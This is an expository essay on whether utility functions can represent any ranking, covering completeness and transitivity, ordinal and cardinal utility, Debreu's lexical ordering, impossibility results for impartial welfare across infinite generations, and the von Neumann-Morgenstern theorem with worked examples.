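# Can a utility function represent any ordering, and are real numbers enough for moral judgement?

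## Orderings, utility functions and what it means for one to represent the other

A utility function assigns a number to each option in a set, with higher numbers for better options. Economists use utility functions to describe what consumers want, decision theorists use them to determine what a rational person would choose under risk, and some moral philosophers use them to describe how good or bad states of affairs are. The mathematics is the same whether the options are ways of getting to work or national health policies, and whether "better" means better in one person's eyes or morally better.

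People often defend the framework by arguing that anyone who can say which of their options is better can put the options in a list and number it. On this argument, everyone with a ranking has a utility function, and the framework covers everything a person values, including duties and prohibitions. The argument appears in the discussion under *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function*, a post on the forum LessWrong that cites work by the philosopher Martin Peterson. One reader had never heard anyone claim, in morals, that B is better than A, C better than B, and yet A better than C, and concluded that a moral scheme without such circles ought to map to a utility function. That is nearly right about when a utility function exists. Another reader objected that one can fit a function to any agent by assigning 1 to what the agent wants to do and 0 to everything else,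 which is "as true as it is irrelevant". This reader has a serious point that the existence of a utility function may show very little.

### Orderings and partial orderings

An ordering is a ranking that is complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two options A and B, either A is at least as good as B or B is at least as good as A. If both hold, A and B tie. Transitive means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The LessWrong reader who ruled out circles relied on something close to transitivity and did not mention completeness.

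A partial ordering is a transitive ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of two more people in the world learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty. Many people would leave this pair unranked, even if they have firm views on many other questions.

Whether it is reasonable to require completeness depends on what a ranking is. Some economists hold that a person's preferences simply are the person's choices, or dispositions to choose. Preferences are then automatically complete, since a person who faces two options will end up with one of them. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and a person may choose without having judged which option is better. So "you can rank your options" can mean either that you will choose something or that you hold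 a view about every pair, and much of the short argument's force comes from confusing the two meanings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring less than completeness. They allow a rational person's preferences to have gaps, provided that someone could fill the gaps without breaking transitivity or any other requirement of rationality.

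### Numbering four actions

A function u represents an ordering if u(A) is at least u(B) exactly when A is at least as good as B. The numbers must therefore reflect every comparison in the ordering and add no others.

Someone finds a wallet in the street and sees four options. Returning it to the owner is best, handing it to the police and leaving it where it lies tie for second, and keeping it is worst. We can assign each action a number by counting the actions it is at least as good as, including itself.

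| Action | Count | Count squared | Ten to the power of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return it to the owner | 4 | 16 | 10,000 |
| Hand it to the police | 3 | 9 | 1,000 |
| Leave it where it lies | 3 | 9 | 1,000 |
| Keep it | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The counts represent the ordering for any finite set of options. Suppose A is at least as good as B. By transitivity, A is also at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so A's count is at least as large as B's. Now suppose A is not at least as good as B. Then, by completeness, B is at least as good as A, and by the same reasoning B's count includes every option in A's. B's count also includes B itself, which A's does not, so B's count is larger.

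The two conditions are also necessary. Of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so an incomplete ranking has no representation. (One can still count in a partial ordering, but the counts will rank pairs about which the person has no view.) The relation "at least as large as" is also transitive, so an intransitive ranking has no representation either. This gives the theorem stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that, for a finite set of options, a utility function exists if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive. The last step of the proof needs the set to be finite, because adding one more item to an infinite count does not make it larger. Some orderings of infinite sets have no representation in real numbers.

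All three columns of numbers in the table represent the finder's ordering equally well. Squaring preserves the order because the counts are all positive, and the larger of two positive numbers has the larger square. The gaps between the numbers do change, however. In the counts, the step from the top action down to the middle pair is half the size of the step from the middle pair to the bottom. After squaring, the two steps are nearly equal (7 and 8), and in the last column the upper step is about nine times the lower. The finder is the same in every column, so the size of a step cannot be a fact about the finder. Such numbers are called ordinal utilities, meaning that only their order is significant and any strictly increasing relabelling works equally well. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) make the same restriction in *Preferences and utility*, at the start of their economics textbook, where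 a preference relation contains a person's ranking of the alternatives but no information about how intensely the person feels.

This already weakens the short argument considerably. Suppose a second finder gives the same ranking but regards keeping the wallet as theft, and so out of the question whatever the money could buy, while the first finder merely thinks it a little shabby. The table fits both of them. The second finder has a utility function, as promised, but it leaves out the part of their view that seemed hard to put into numbers.

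A utility function can assign 1 to what an agent wants to do and 0 to everything else. It then represents an ordering with two tiers, and someone who knows only what the agent did can always write it down afterwards. Because such a function can be made to fit any conduct, its fit is not evidence of anything. A utility function is informative when the ranking comes from another source, such as the person's judgements or the principles of a moral theory, and could have turned out not to be an ordering.

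### Actions, outcomes and gambles

The wallet example was about actions, the things a person can do. People also rank outcomes, which are the ways things may turn out, and gambles, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Writers on utility switch between the three, often without saying so, and a claim proved for one may be false or unproven for another.

Whether a utility function can represent an ordering of actions may depend on whether it is defined on actions or on outcomes. Suppose the finder can return the wallet with a true account of where it was, or with a lie that makes the finder look braver, and that the owner gets everything back either way and never learns the difference. Someone who minds lying will rank the honest return above the dishonest one. Counting can give the two actions different numbers, but if the outcome of both is "the owner has the wallet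 back", a function defined on outcomes must assign them the same number, so it cannot represent this ordering. One could include the lie in the description of the outcome. How much the description may include, and what problems including more creates, is a central question in disputes over whether every moral theory can take the form of a ranking of outcomes, and the counting proof does not help answer it.

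If a utility function represents only a person's ranking of outcomes, averaging its numbers gives no usable advice about gambles, even when the ranking is complete. The following example slightly expands one from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Four outcomes have the ordinal utilities 5, 4, 2 and 0. One coin toss leads to the second-best or third-best outcome, and another leads to the best or the worst. The first toss looks better because its average utility is 3, while the second's is 2.5. If the best outcome is relabelled 10, the second toss averages 5 and looks better instead. The relabelling is legitimate because it keeps the four outcomes in the same order.

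A ranking of all gambles includes a ranking of outcomes, because a certain outcome is a gamble with probability 1. But a probability can be any number from 0 to 1, so even two outcomes of unequal value generate infinitely many gambles, and the counting proof doesn't cover them. Most decisions worth worrying about involve gambles. For example, the police may lose the wallet, and a passer-by may pocket it if the finder leaves it on the pavement. Once the finder takes such possibilities into account, ranking the actions means ranking gambles.

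### Three meanings of "utility"

The word "utility" itself makes these slides easier. In ordinary English it means usefulness, as the philosopher John Broome notes in *Utility* (Broome 1991). Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, narrowed it to one sort of usefulness, "that property in any object, whereby it tends to produce benefit", pleasure or happiness. Bentham's utility was therefore a property of the things that produce happiness, rather than a quantity of happiness, as is commonly thought. *‘Utility’* (Broome 1999), the same essay as a book chapter, describes how W. S. Jevons adopted Bentham's definition in economics in the 1870s. Later economists used the word for the good an object does instead of its tendency to do good, and a person's "utility" came to mean how well off the person is. This is the sense in which a utilitarian adds up utilities across a population.

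An ordinal utility index records only how a person ranks the options. Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist, introduced it in 1906, and John Hicks and Roy Allen supplied the terms "ordinal" and "cardinal" utility in 1934. Much of the theory of consumer choice needs only this ranking. A shopper with a fixed budget and known prices faces no risk, so an economist can predict the purchase from which affordable basket the shopper ranks highest. In this sense, a person who chooses what they most prefer maximises utility by definition. They may not be better off, since people may prefer things that are bad for them.

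Frank Ramsey described the index for gambles in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its best-known form in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the construction with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1. Bangkok's number is the chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, that the person would find exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that chance is three quarters, Bangkok gets ¾. A gamble's number then equals its expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes (here ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1). The two starting numbers can be chosen freely, as long as Cardiff's is higher, but they determine all the others. Starting from 1 and 5, for example, gives Bangkok 4. On both scales the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step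 from Bangkok to Cardiff. An index whose ratios of differences are meaningful in this way is cardinal. Squaring the numbers, which was harmless in the wallet table, would not work here, because Bangkok would drop to 9/16 while the equally good gamble stayed at ¾. Not every ordering of gambles allows this construction, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms state the conditions under which it works.

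The cardinal index represents which gambles you would accept. *Pinpointing Utility*, another LessWrong post, warns against reading it as a measure of how good things are, and quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern's account of numerical utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". The post's example is a gamble that doubles your remaining years of life with probability 0.6 and otherwise kills you at once. If death now has utility 0 and your present expectation of life has utility 1, refusing the gamble implies that twice that span has a utility below 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The second stretch of years therefore adds less than two thirds of the utility that the first one adds. You may still have excellent reasons, unconnected with risk, for thinking that a year is worth the same whenever it comes, but those reasons don't affect the index.

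Broome argues in *Lessons from economics* that economists fell into this confusion and that many moral philosophers have since copied it. His main example is John Harsanyi, who wrote in 1975 that the von Neumann-Morgenstern function is, "as its name shows", a utility function, and concluded that it indicates how much importance a person attaches to various goals. But the name is not evidence for that conclusion. Kenneth Arrow had pointed out in 1951 that one could just as well replace the index with its square and describe people as maximising the expected value of the square root of the new index. In the holidays example, the square root of 9/16 is ¾ again. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, so the behaviour cannot establish that either one is the true scale of welfare. The index may still measure wellbeing, and Broome thinks Harsanyi's own work contained a much better argument that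 it does, but he rejects inferring this from the word "utility".

The confusion matters most when someone adds up utilities across people. Two travellers may give identical answers about all three holidays and every gamble among them, and so have the same indices, even though one would love Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least. A utilitarian deciding which of them should get the Cardiff holiday needs to know this difference, and must find it out some other way.

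The short argument therefore conflates two questions. The mathematical question is which rankings real numbers can represent. For a finite set of options, they can represent all orderings and nothing else. Infinite sets and gambles require further conditions, which a moral view may not meet. The philosophical question is what follows about the values behind a ranking when it can be represented. Many decision theorists have hoped that a lot follows, including an account of what utilities are and a reason to maximise their expected value. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that representation theorems can supply neither.

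## Which orderings can be written in real numbers, and which cannot

Counting how many options each one beats works only for finite sets of options. Suppose that any finite string of letters is a word and that someone ranks words in dictionary order, with later words better. The words a, aa, aaa and so on all come before b, so b and c each beat infinitely many words. Since both counts are infinite, we can't use them to rank c above b.

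Infinite sets of options are common. Sums of money, lengths of life and levels of welfare can differ by amounts as small as you like, and people who state a moral principle about them usually mean it to hold for every amount. Mathematicians know exactly which orderings of infinite sets have utility functions.

### Options that can be listed

Weighting the items before adding them up solves the problem with the dictionary. A set is countable if its members can be listed in a sequence that reaches each one after finitely many steps. Words are countable because one can list the 26 one-letter words, then the 676 two-letter words, and so on. The list need not follow the ranking. The first option on the list gets a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and the nth 1/2^n, so the weights add up to 1. The utility of an option x, written u(x), is then the sum of the weights of all the options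 ranked below x.

This function represents the ordering for much the same reason as the counts did in the wallet example. If x beats y, then x beats everything y beats and also y itself. Since y is kth on the list, u(x) exceeds u(y) by at least 1/2^k. Two options that tie beat exactly the same options and get the same number. In the dictionary, b is second on the list, so c's number exceeds b's by at least 1/4.

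Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, proves the same result by assigning numbers to the options one at a time. Each new option goes above all the earlier ones, below them all, or between two of them, where there is always room because a fraction lies between any two different numbers. His theorem is slightly more general than the one above. Tied options can share a number, so it is enough for the ordering to have countably many levels, where a level is a set of options that all tie with one another. The theorem therefore covers some orderings of uncountably many options.

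### The exact condition

An ordering can have uncountably many levels and still have a utility function. If someone prefers more money to less, in any real amount, the amount itself is a utility function. The levels are uncountable because the real numbers cannot be put in a list, as Georg Cantor showed in the nineteenth century. Given any list of decimals, one can write a decimal that differs from the first in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on, so that it appears nowhere on the list. Using only the digits 4 and 5 in the new decimal avoids trouble with numbers that have two decimal forms.

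Fractions are countable, and whenever one sum of money is larger than another, some fractional sum lies between them. The general theorem is that an ordering has a utility function if and only if there is a similar countable set of options, which I will call markers, such that whenever x beats y, some marker lies between them or ties with one of them. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, traces the theorem back to Cantor in 1895, with explicit statements by the mathematician Garrett Birkhoff in 1948 and the economist Gérard Debreu in 1954. Debreu credited Leonard Savage with the version that allows ties. Without ties the condition would be too strict, because in a finite set nothing lies strictly between the best option and the second best. With ties, either of the two can be the marker.

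We can show that markers suffice by listing them and scoring each option against each marker: 2 if the option beats the marker, 1 if they tie, and 0 if the option loses. (Mandler uses this three-way score in a related proof.) Let u(x) be x's score against the first marker divided by 2, plus its score against the second divided by 4, and so on. If x is at least as good as y, then x scores at least as high as y against every marker. If x beats y, there is a marker between them, which x does not lose to and y does not beat. So x scores at least 1 against this marker, and y scores at most 1. They cannot both score 1, because then both would tie with the marker and therefore with each other. So x scores higher than y against this marker, and u(x) is larger than u(y).

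Markers are also necessary. Suppose that u represents an ordering. The number line has countably many intervals with fractions for endpoints. From each interval that contains the utility of some option, pick one such option as a marker. Now take any x that beats y. If the utility of a third option z lies strictly between theirs, some interval with fractional endpoints contains u(z) and lies inside the gap from u(y) to u(x), so the marker picked from that interval lies between x and y. The remaining pairs are jumps, in which x beats y and no option lies strictly between them. No option has a utility strictly between u(y) and u(x) in a jump, so the gaps belonging to different jumps cannot overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, so there are only countably many jumps, and the set of markers stays countable when the upper end of each jump is added.

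Fishburn concedes that the condition has no simple, intuitive interpretation, but part of it is easy to picture. An ordering with uncountably many jumps has no utility function.

### Debreu's lexical plane

Debreu's counterexample has uncountably many jumps, or something close to them. Each option is a pair of real numbers (a, b), and a has lexical priority over b, meaning that b is used only to break exact ties in a. For example, a could be the length of someone's life in years and b a sum of money. The ordering is transitive, and it is complete because any two pairs differ in a, differ only in b, or are identical.

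*Utility Maximization 2*, a set of lecture slides by Dean, gives a short proof that no utility function represents this ordering. Suppose that a utility function u does. For every real number a, the pair (a, 2) ranks above the pair (a, 1), so u(a, 2) is larger than u(a, 1), and there is an interval between the two numbers. If a′ is larger than a, then (a′, 1) ranks above (a, 2), so the interval for a′ lies entirely above the interval for a. No two intervals therefore overlap, and if we choose a fraction from each, the fractions are all different. There must then be at least as many fractions as real numbers. This is impossible because the real numbers, unlike the fractions, cannot be listed, so u does not exist.

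The proof uses only two sums of money, 1 and 2. So even someone who ranks lives of every possible length, first by length and then only by whether they come with a small prize, has no utility function.

Cantor discovered ways to give every point of a plane its own real number, so the failure can't be explained by saying that a plane has too many points to fit onto a line, as textbooks often do according to Mandler. For numbers between 0 and 1, one can interleave the digits, so that the pair 0.25 and 0.81 becomes 0.2851. Someone who ranked pairs (a, b) by this number would compare the first digit of a, then the first digit of b, then the second digit of a, and so on, and would never be indifferent between two different pairs. This ordering makes as many distinctions as Debreu's, but the interleaved number represents it. The difference is that in Debreu's ordering the person must go through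 infinitely many digits of a before reaching the first digit of b. More generally, Mandler proves that if a person applies criteria in sequence, each with finitely many levels, and the first criterion to separate two options decides between them, the ordering has a utility function, provided that every criterion comes after only finitely many others.

The problem can also arise in one dimension, as in this example, adapted slightly from Fishburn. Someone wants a clock that is as accurate as possible and, of two clocks that are equally wrong, prefers the fast one to the slow one. One number describes each clock completely. But for every size of error, the fast clock ranks just above the slow clock, with nothing in between. There are uncountably many sizes of error, so there are uncountably many jumps.

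Beardon and colleagues (2002), in *The non-existence of a utility function*, study the structure of orderings that lack one. Such orderings need not resemble the lexical plane. Some are too long, such as the first uncountable ordinal, which has uncountably many levels although each level has only countably many below it. Every level has a next level immediately above it, so a utility function would again need uncountably many separate intervals. Mandler uses this ordering to show that orderings without utility functions differ greatly in how hard they are to describe. One can capture the lexical plane with countably many yes-or-no criteria, by asking first whether a reaches each fraction and then whether b does, but the long ordering needs uncountably many. So a person's values can lack a utility function and still be as simple as "life first, then money".

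### Discontinuous preferences can have utility functions

People often say that the lexical plane has no utility function because it violates continuity. An ordering has topological continuity if small enough changes in an option never reverse a strict preference or turn it into a tie. (A different condition, on gambles, is also called continuity.) The lexical plane does violate topological continuity. Eighty years of life with $2 is better than eighty years with $1, but shortening the first life by any amount, even a second, makes it the worse option.

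Continuity is sufficient for a utility function when finitely many real numbers describe each option and any mixture of two options is also an option. Dean's proof takes an option x that beats y and considers the straight line between them. If no option on the line were strictly between x and y in the ordering, every option on it would be either at least as good as x or no better than y. We could then halve the line repeatedly, each time keeping a half with one end of each kind, and the two ends would close in on a single option. By continuity, that option would be both at least as good as x and no better than y, which is impossible because x beats y. So some option z lies strictly between x and y in the ordering, and by continuity so does every option close enough to z. At least one of these has fractional coordinates. The options with fractional coordinates are countable, so they can serve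 as the markers.

But an ordering doesn't have to be continuous to have a utility function. Suppose someone counts only whole dollars, and so prefers $5.00 to $4.50 but is indifferent between $4.99 and $4.50. Taking any amount off the $5.00, however small, removes the preference, so the ordering is discontinuous. Rounding down still represents it, giving 5 to $5.00 and 4 to both $4.99 and $4.50. No continuous utility function can represent it, because only continuous preferences have one, as Dean also proves. The person who interleaves digits likewise has a utility function, but not a continuous one.

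The mistake probably persists because economists usually want a continuous function, which guarantees that a shopper with a fixed budget has a best affordable basket. They lose little by assuming from the start that preferences are continuous. A moral philosopher who asks whether a view has any real-valued representation at all cannot make that assumption.

### Deaths before money

Lexical priority does not rule out a utility function either. Suppose an official ranks policies by the number of deaths they cause, with fewer better, and considers money only when two policies cause the same number. The following function represents this ordering:

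u = −deaths + (1/π) arctan(m)

Here m is the policy's financial gain in thousands of dollars, and is negative for a loss. The arctangent rises with m but stays between −π/2 and π/2, so dividing it by π keeps the money term strictly between −½ and ½. Any difference in money therefore changes the total by less than 1, while a single death changes it by exactly 1.

| Deaths | Money | Utility |
|---|---|---|
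| 2 | loss of $1,000 | −2.25 |
| 2 | loss of $1 million | −2.49968 |
| 3 | gain of $1 billion | −2.5000003 |
| 3 | none | −3 |

The official would rather lose a million dollars and have two deaths than gain a billion and have three, and the utility function ranks these outcomes the same way. The utilities are ordinal, so the size of the difference between them, about three ten-thousandths, has no meaning. Averaging them over gambles would destroy the absolute priority of avoiding deaths over gaining money.

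The function works because deaths come in whole numbers, which leaves a gap between each number and the next where every possible amount of money can fit. We can also make room for money when the first value has no such gaps. Suppose it is a survival rate, which may be any fraction from 0 to 1, so that there is always another rate between any two. We can list the fractions and give the nth one an interval of width 1/2^n. We then lay the intervals along the line in order of the fractions' size, not their order in the list, so that the interval for a given rate starts at the sum of the widths for all lower rates. Finally, we squeeze the amounts of money into each interval as before.

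Shi, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences*, prove the general rule. If a finite number of values are ranked in lexical order, and each has at least two levels and a utility function of its own, then the whole ordering has a utility function if and only if every value except the last has countably many levels. The last value can have as many levels as there are real numbers, because no later value has to break ties within them. An infinite sequence of values has no last one, so all of them must have countably many levels.

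The order of the values therefore matters, as does the way they are measured. An official who puts the number of deaths before exact sums of money has a utility function, but one who puts exact sums of money before deaths does not. An official who puts exact length of life before money has none either, unless lifespans are recorded to the nearest day. Each of these officials refuses to trade any amount of the first value for any amount of the second. Whether a utility function exists depends on how finely the first value can vary, not on how absolute its priority is. A moral philosopher therefore cannot support the claim that some values absolutely outweigh others by pointing out that the lexical plane has no utility function, and an opponent cannot rebut the claim by using the arctangent to construct one for a different ordering.

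### Welfare across infinitely many generations

The difficulty with the lexical plane also arises for two principles that many moral philosophers accept. If the human race continues for ever, each possible future can be described by an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for the welfare of each generation. The Pareto principle holds that if every generation is at least as well off in one future as in another, and some generation is better off, then the first future is better. Impartiality holds that if two generations swap levels of welfare, the future is exactly as good as before. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, defended impartiality on the ground that "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness".

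None of the obvious formulas satisfies both Pareto and impartiality. Total welfare is infinite whether every generation has welfare 1 or every generation has welfare ½, so it does not rank the first case higher. Economists get finite totals by discounting, which gives each generation less weight than the one before, but this violates impartiality. The long-run average treats generations alike, but it does not rise when only one generation's welfare improves, so it violates Pareto.

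Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that every other formula fails too. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, reports their result that no real-valued function represents an ordering that satisfies both principles. One can prove this with Debreu's device of separate intervals, using only two levels of welfare, well off and badly off.

The fractions between 0 and 1 can be listed, so we can pair the nth fraction with the nth generation. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the future in which a generation is well off exactly when its fraction is below r, and let y(r) be the same future with one more generation well off. By Pareto, y(r) is better than x(r), so a utility function would give y(r) a higher number, with an interval between the two values. If s is a larger number in the same range, infinitely many fractions lie between r and s,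 so infinitely many generations that are badly off in x(r) are well off in x(s). If the extra generation in y(r) is one of these, x(s) is better than y(r) by Pareto. If it is not, it can exchange places with one of them. By impartiality, the exchange leaves y(r) exactly as good as before, and Pareto again makes x(s) better. Either way, the interval for s lies wholly above the interval for r. Every real number between 0 and 1 would therefore need its own interval, and each interval would contain a fraction that no other interval contains. There are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such utility function exists.

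An ordering that satisfies both principles does exist, as Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980. Zame sketches the argument. One future counts as better than another if, after some reshuffling of finitely many generations, the first is better than the second by Pareto. This gives a partial ordering that respects both principles but leaves many pairs of futures unranked. Edward Szpilrajn had shown in 1930 that any partial ordering can be extended to a complete one that keeps every strict preference. His method takes an unranked pair, ranks it either way, adds whatever rankings transitivity then requires, and repeats. With infinitely many options the process never ends, and the proof relies on the Axiom of Choice. According to this axiom, for any collection of non-empty sets there is a function that picks one member from each, even when nobody can state a rule for picking.

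Together, the two theorems refute the claim that real numbers can represent any ordering. Svensson's ordering is complete, transitive and morally attractive, and it has no utility function. But it would be odd to say that anyone can rank futures by it. Zame proves that its existence does not follow from the usual axioms of set theory if one replaces the Axiom of Choice with a weaker axiom that suffices for nearly all of economics and classical analysis. He also proves that no one can describe such an ordering explicitly, in the sense that no one can write down a formula and prove from the standard axioms that it defines one.

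Both results rest on a theorem about probability. Suppose two futures are drawn at random, with each generation's welfare spread evenly between 0 and 1. Zame shows that, for any ordering of this kind, the probability that the first future is better than the second is undefined. If it were defined, the second would be better with the same probability, by symmetry. Reshuffling finitely many generations doesn't change which future is better, and under a standard law of probability, an event that such reshuffling cannot affect has probability 0 or 1. The two futures cannot each be better than the other, so each probability is 0, and two random futures almost certainly tie. Zame then takes a typical future and considers the futures that tie with it, leaving out those in which some generation has too little room for improvement. The margins are chosen so that more than half of all futures remain.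 If every generation in each of these becomes slightly better off, the improved futures still make up more than half of all futures, but by Pareto they are now better than the typical future. The futures that tie with the typical future and the futures that are better than it would then each make up more than half of all futures, which is impossible.

Luc Lauwers reached a similar conclusion by a different route in 2010. Greinecker and Nielsen summarise his result in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, a correction to Zame's paper of the same title. An ordering of this kind, they report, would give rise to a non-Ramsey set, which is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers so irregular that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets inside the collection and others outside it. The correction concerns another of Zame's claims, that an ordering satisfying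 both principles must leave almost all pairs of futures tied. Greinecker and Nielsen use Szpilrajn's theorem to construct one that strictly ranks almost every pair. Zame's results about existence and description still hold, because the step that fails in his proof of that claim is valid where he uses it to prove them.

Some impartial orderings can be described explicitly even though they have no utility function. For example, we can rank futures in which welfare eventually settles at a constant level, first by that level. If two futures settle at the same level, only finitely many generations fare differently in them, so we can add up the differences and prefer the future with the larger total. This rule ranks every pair and satisfies both Pareto and impartiality. If welfare levels can be any real numbers, the rule has no utility function, for the same reason as the lexical plane. For each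 level, a future that stays there throughout is slightly worse than one that also gives the first generation a little extra, and every future that settles at a higher level beats both. If welfare levels must be fractions, there are only countably many such futures, and the weighted sum from the dictionary example gives a utility function.

The impossibility therefore depends on which futures one considers, as well as on the principles. Basu and Mitra, in *Possibility Theorems for Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams Equitably*, later showed that a real-valued function can be impartial in various cases where one weakens Pareto or restricts the set of futures. But Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2009), in *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams*, showed that the impossibility remains under a weaker Pareto-type principle, which does not require a future to rank higher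 when only finitely many generations are better off.

### Do people distinguish only finitely many options?

A practical reader may object that all this depends on distinctions nobody can make. No one can tell a life of eighty years from one a billionth of a second longer, and banks do not record irrational numbers of cents. If a person can distinguish only finitely many options, the counting proof applies and a utility function can represent their ordering.

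This is largely right about how people actually choose. Mandler notes that k yes-or-no criteria, applied in order, can separate at most 2^k levels. Twenty criteria can separate about a million levels, which is still a finite number. People do seem to use lexical rules. Shi and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment in which about two thirds of the participants used them to evaluate smartphones. Each feature of a phone has only a few levels, so these participants could have had utility functions while still following their rules.

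But limited powers of discrimination do not usually produce an ordering with finitely many levels. Fishburn gives the example of a person who likes coffee black and is indifferent between no sugar and one grain, between one grain and two, and so on, yet prefers no sugar to a thousand grains. In an ordering, ties are transitive, so a chain of a thousand ties would make the two ends tie as well. The coffee drinker therefore does not have an ordering, and no utility function represents these preferences. Fishburn quotes W. E. Armstrong, who in 1950 attributed such cases to "the imperfect powers of discrimination of the human mind". Numbers can still describe many of these cases if each option gets a margin as well as a number, and one option counts as better only when its number exceeds the sum of the other's number and margin. But then a higher number does not always mean a better option, so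 this is not representation in the original sense. Transitive ties require sharp boundaries, like those of a person who counts only whole dollars and so distinguishes $4.99 from $5.00 but not from $4.00. Such boundaries may be sensible in accounting, but human perception does not have them.

The objection also helps little with infinitely many generations, where the proof needed only two levels of welfare. Sorting these futures into finitely many levels would violate Pareto, because one can start with a future in which everyone is badly off and improve it one generation at a time without end. A better reply is that there will be only finitely many generations. That may well be true, but it is a prediction about the human race rather than a fact about what people can distinguish.

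What people can distinguish doesn't matter when the ordering belongs to a moral theory. Someone who holds that any extra length of life comes before any sum of money is not describing how well they can tell lifespans apart. We can round the lifespans and obtain a utility function, but its numbers will depend on the rounding. Suppose that the sums of money at stake never exceed $1 million, and that we try the simplest kind of function, u = K × years + dollars. To preserve the priority of life, K must be large enough for the smallest recorded difference in lifespan to outweigh $1 million. If we record lifespans to the nearest day, K must be more than 365 million. To the nearest hour, it must be more than 8.76 billion, and to the nearest second, more than 31 trillion. The required K changes with the rounding while the person's view stays the same, so an economist would be wrong to take K as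 the value in dollars that this person places on a year of life. Some value of K works at each level of precision, but no value works for all of them, and Debreu's proof rules out every other kind of function as well.

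## What changes when the options are gambles

A ranking of outcomes does not determine which gambles are better. If someone ranks A above B and B above C, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit that ranking and make a coin toss between A and C exactly as good as B. The utilities 100, 2 and 1 also fit the ranking, but they make the toss far better than B.

The ranking alone settles the easy cases. The average utility of any gamble over A, B and C equals C's utility, plus the step in utility from C to B times the chance of getting B or better, plus the step from B to A times the chance of getting A. If one gamble offers a better chance of A than another and at least as good a chance of B or better, it has the higher average however large the two steps are. But if each gamble is ahead on one of the two chances, the sizes of the steps determine which has the higher average. Nearly every difficult decision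 is of this kind, where one option offers a better chance of the best outcome and the other a better chance of avoiding the worst.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern therefore started from a ranking of gambles instead of outcomes. They considered every gamble over a finite set of outcomes, including gambles whose prizes are other gambles, and assumed that only the overall chance of each outcome matters, not the number of stages. They imposed four axioms on the ranking. Completeness and transitivity require it to be an ordering, and the other two are new.

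- The Archimedean axiom: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gambles between A and C are better than B and some are worse.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which of them is preferred.

The theorem is that a ranking of gambles satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function assigns each outcome a real number such that the gamble with the higher expected utility always ranks higher.

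The proof uses the method from the holidays example to find the numbers, and the axioms justify that method. Suppose a patient's best outcome is full recovery, the worst is no improvement, and partial recovery is in between. A standard gamble offers some chance of full recovery and otherwise no improvement. We can picture it as drawing one of 100 tickets, some of which win.

A standard gamble with more winning tickets is better. If one has 70 winning tickets out of 100 and another has 60, they differ in only ten tickets, which bring full recovery in the first gamble and no improvement in the second. By independence, the patient can ignore the other ninety.

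Partial recovery then ties with exactly one standard gamble. By the Archimedean axiom, some standard gambles are better than partial recovery and some are worse, so they must switch from worse to better at some threshold chance of full recovery. Suppose the gamble at the threshold were better than partial recovery. By the same axiom, we could mix in a small extra chance of no improvement and the gamble would still be better. But it would now be below the threshold, where all gambles are worse. A similar argument shows that the threshold gamble cannot be worse than partial recovery, so the two tie. If the threshold is a 70% chance, partial recovery has a utility of 0.7, on a scale where full recovery has 1 and no improvement has 0.

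A treatment might have a 20% chance of full recovery, a 50% chance of partial recovery and a 30% chance of no improvement. Independence lets us replace partial recovery with the standard gamble that ties with it, which has a 70% chance of full recovery. Half of 70% is 35%, and adding the original 20% makes the treatment exactly as good as a 55% chance of full recovery. Its expected utility is also 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.55. Every gamble ties in this way with the standard gamble whose chance of the best outcome equals its expected utility. Standard gambles rank by that chance, so all gambles rank by expected utility. This patient would therefore rather have partial recovery for certain, with a utility of 0.7, than the treatment.

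The converse is easier to prove. For instance, someone who ranks gambles by expected utility satisfies independence, because mixing two gambles with the same third one in the same proportion shrinks the difference between their expected utilities but never reverses it.

As with the holidays, we can choose only the zero and the unit, so any other function v that works has the form v = a × u + b, where a is positive. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 now describe a different person from 100, 2 and 1. The first person would exchange B for any gamble with more than a 50% chance of A, and the second would accept any chance above about 1%.

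### The official who puts deaths before money

Suppose we use the official's utility function, −deaths + (1/π) arctan(m) with m in thousands of dollars, to advise the official about gambles. A policy is certain to bring in $1,000 but may cause one death. The arctangent of 1 is π/4, so the money adds 0.25 to utility and a death subtracts 1. The policy therefore raises expected utility as long as the risk of the death is below 25%. If it brought in a billion dollars instead, it would raise expected utility at any risk up to just under 50%.

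No one who puts lives before money would accept these verdicts. They also depend on an arbitrary choice of unit, since we could just as well have measured the money in dollars or in millions.

| Unit for m | Utility of $1,000 | Highest acceptable risk of one death |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 0.4997 | 49.97% |
| Thousands of dollars | 0.25 | 25% |
| Millions of dollars | 0.0003 | 0.03% |

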